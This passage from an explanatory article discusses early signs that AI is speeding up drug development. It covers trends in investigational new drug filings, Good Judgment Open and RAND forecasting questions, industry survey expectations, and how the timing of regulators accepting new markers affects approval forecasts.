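| Feedback loop | Epoch's index gains clearly more than 15 points a year for two years | A rise in the share of code that AI writes |
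| Experimental capacity | The yearly number of new compounds and trial starts keeps rising faster | More predicted structures |
| Shorter trials | Regulators accept early markers of benefit for several chronic diseases | Faster review of a few drugs |

For drugs, experimental capacity should give the earliest warning, because companies must apply for permission before testing a candidate in people. On the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, a question from the drug company Roche covers such applications by AI drug companies in the United States, China, Australia and Hong Kong. It excludes drugs for which a company had already announced an application, so filing for the same drug in a second country doesn't raise the count. Growth in first applications of 10% one year, 20% the next and 40% the year after would be a reason to expect a surge in trials, though not yet in approvals.

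The industry's own expectations are much lower. According to survey data reported by Axios, the number of new drug programmes could grow by more than 10% in three to five years. Even over three years, 10% growth is only about 3% a year. Axios also reports that drug companies are spending heavily on software that simulates toxicity, so these low expectations don't reflect a lack of interest in AI.

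Confirmed discoveries are another early sign, and the count starts low enough that a surge would stand out. Stanford HAI notes that scientists had validated Google's AI Co-Scientist, which proposes hypotheses, in three areas of biomedicine. An increase from three to thirty and then to several hundred would deserve attention if people outside the companies had checked the results.

In *Will the FDA accept an Investigational New Drug (IND) application*, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asks forecasters whether, by the end of 2035, the FDA will accept an application for human testing whose preclinical evidence comes entirely from computer simulation. Regulators currently treat simulations as a supplement to laboratory and animal tests, so acceptance would show unusual trust in AI's predictions. But it would shorten development only before Phase I, so it should raise a forecast for approvals much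 less than an accepted early marker would.

When a sign appears matters as much as how strong it is. If regulators accepted a new marker for Alzheimer's disease in 2027, it could still help drugs already in Phase II reach patients by 2031. If they accepted it in 2030, a forecaster should hardly change the estimate for 2031 but raise the one for 2035.
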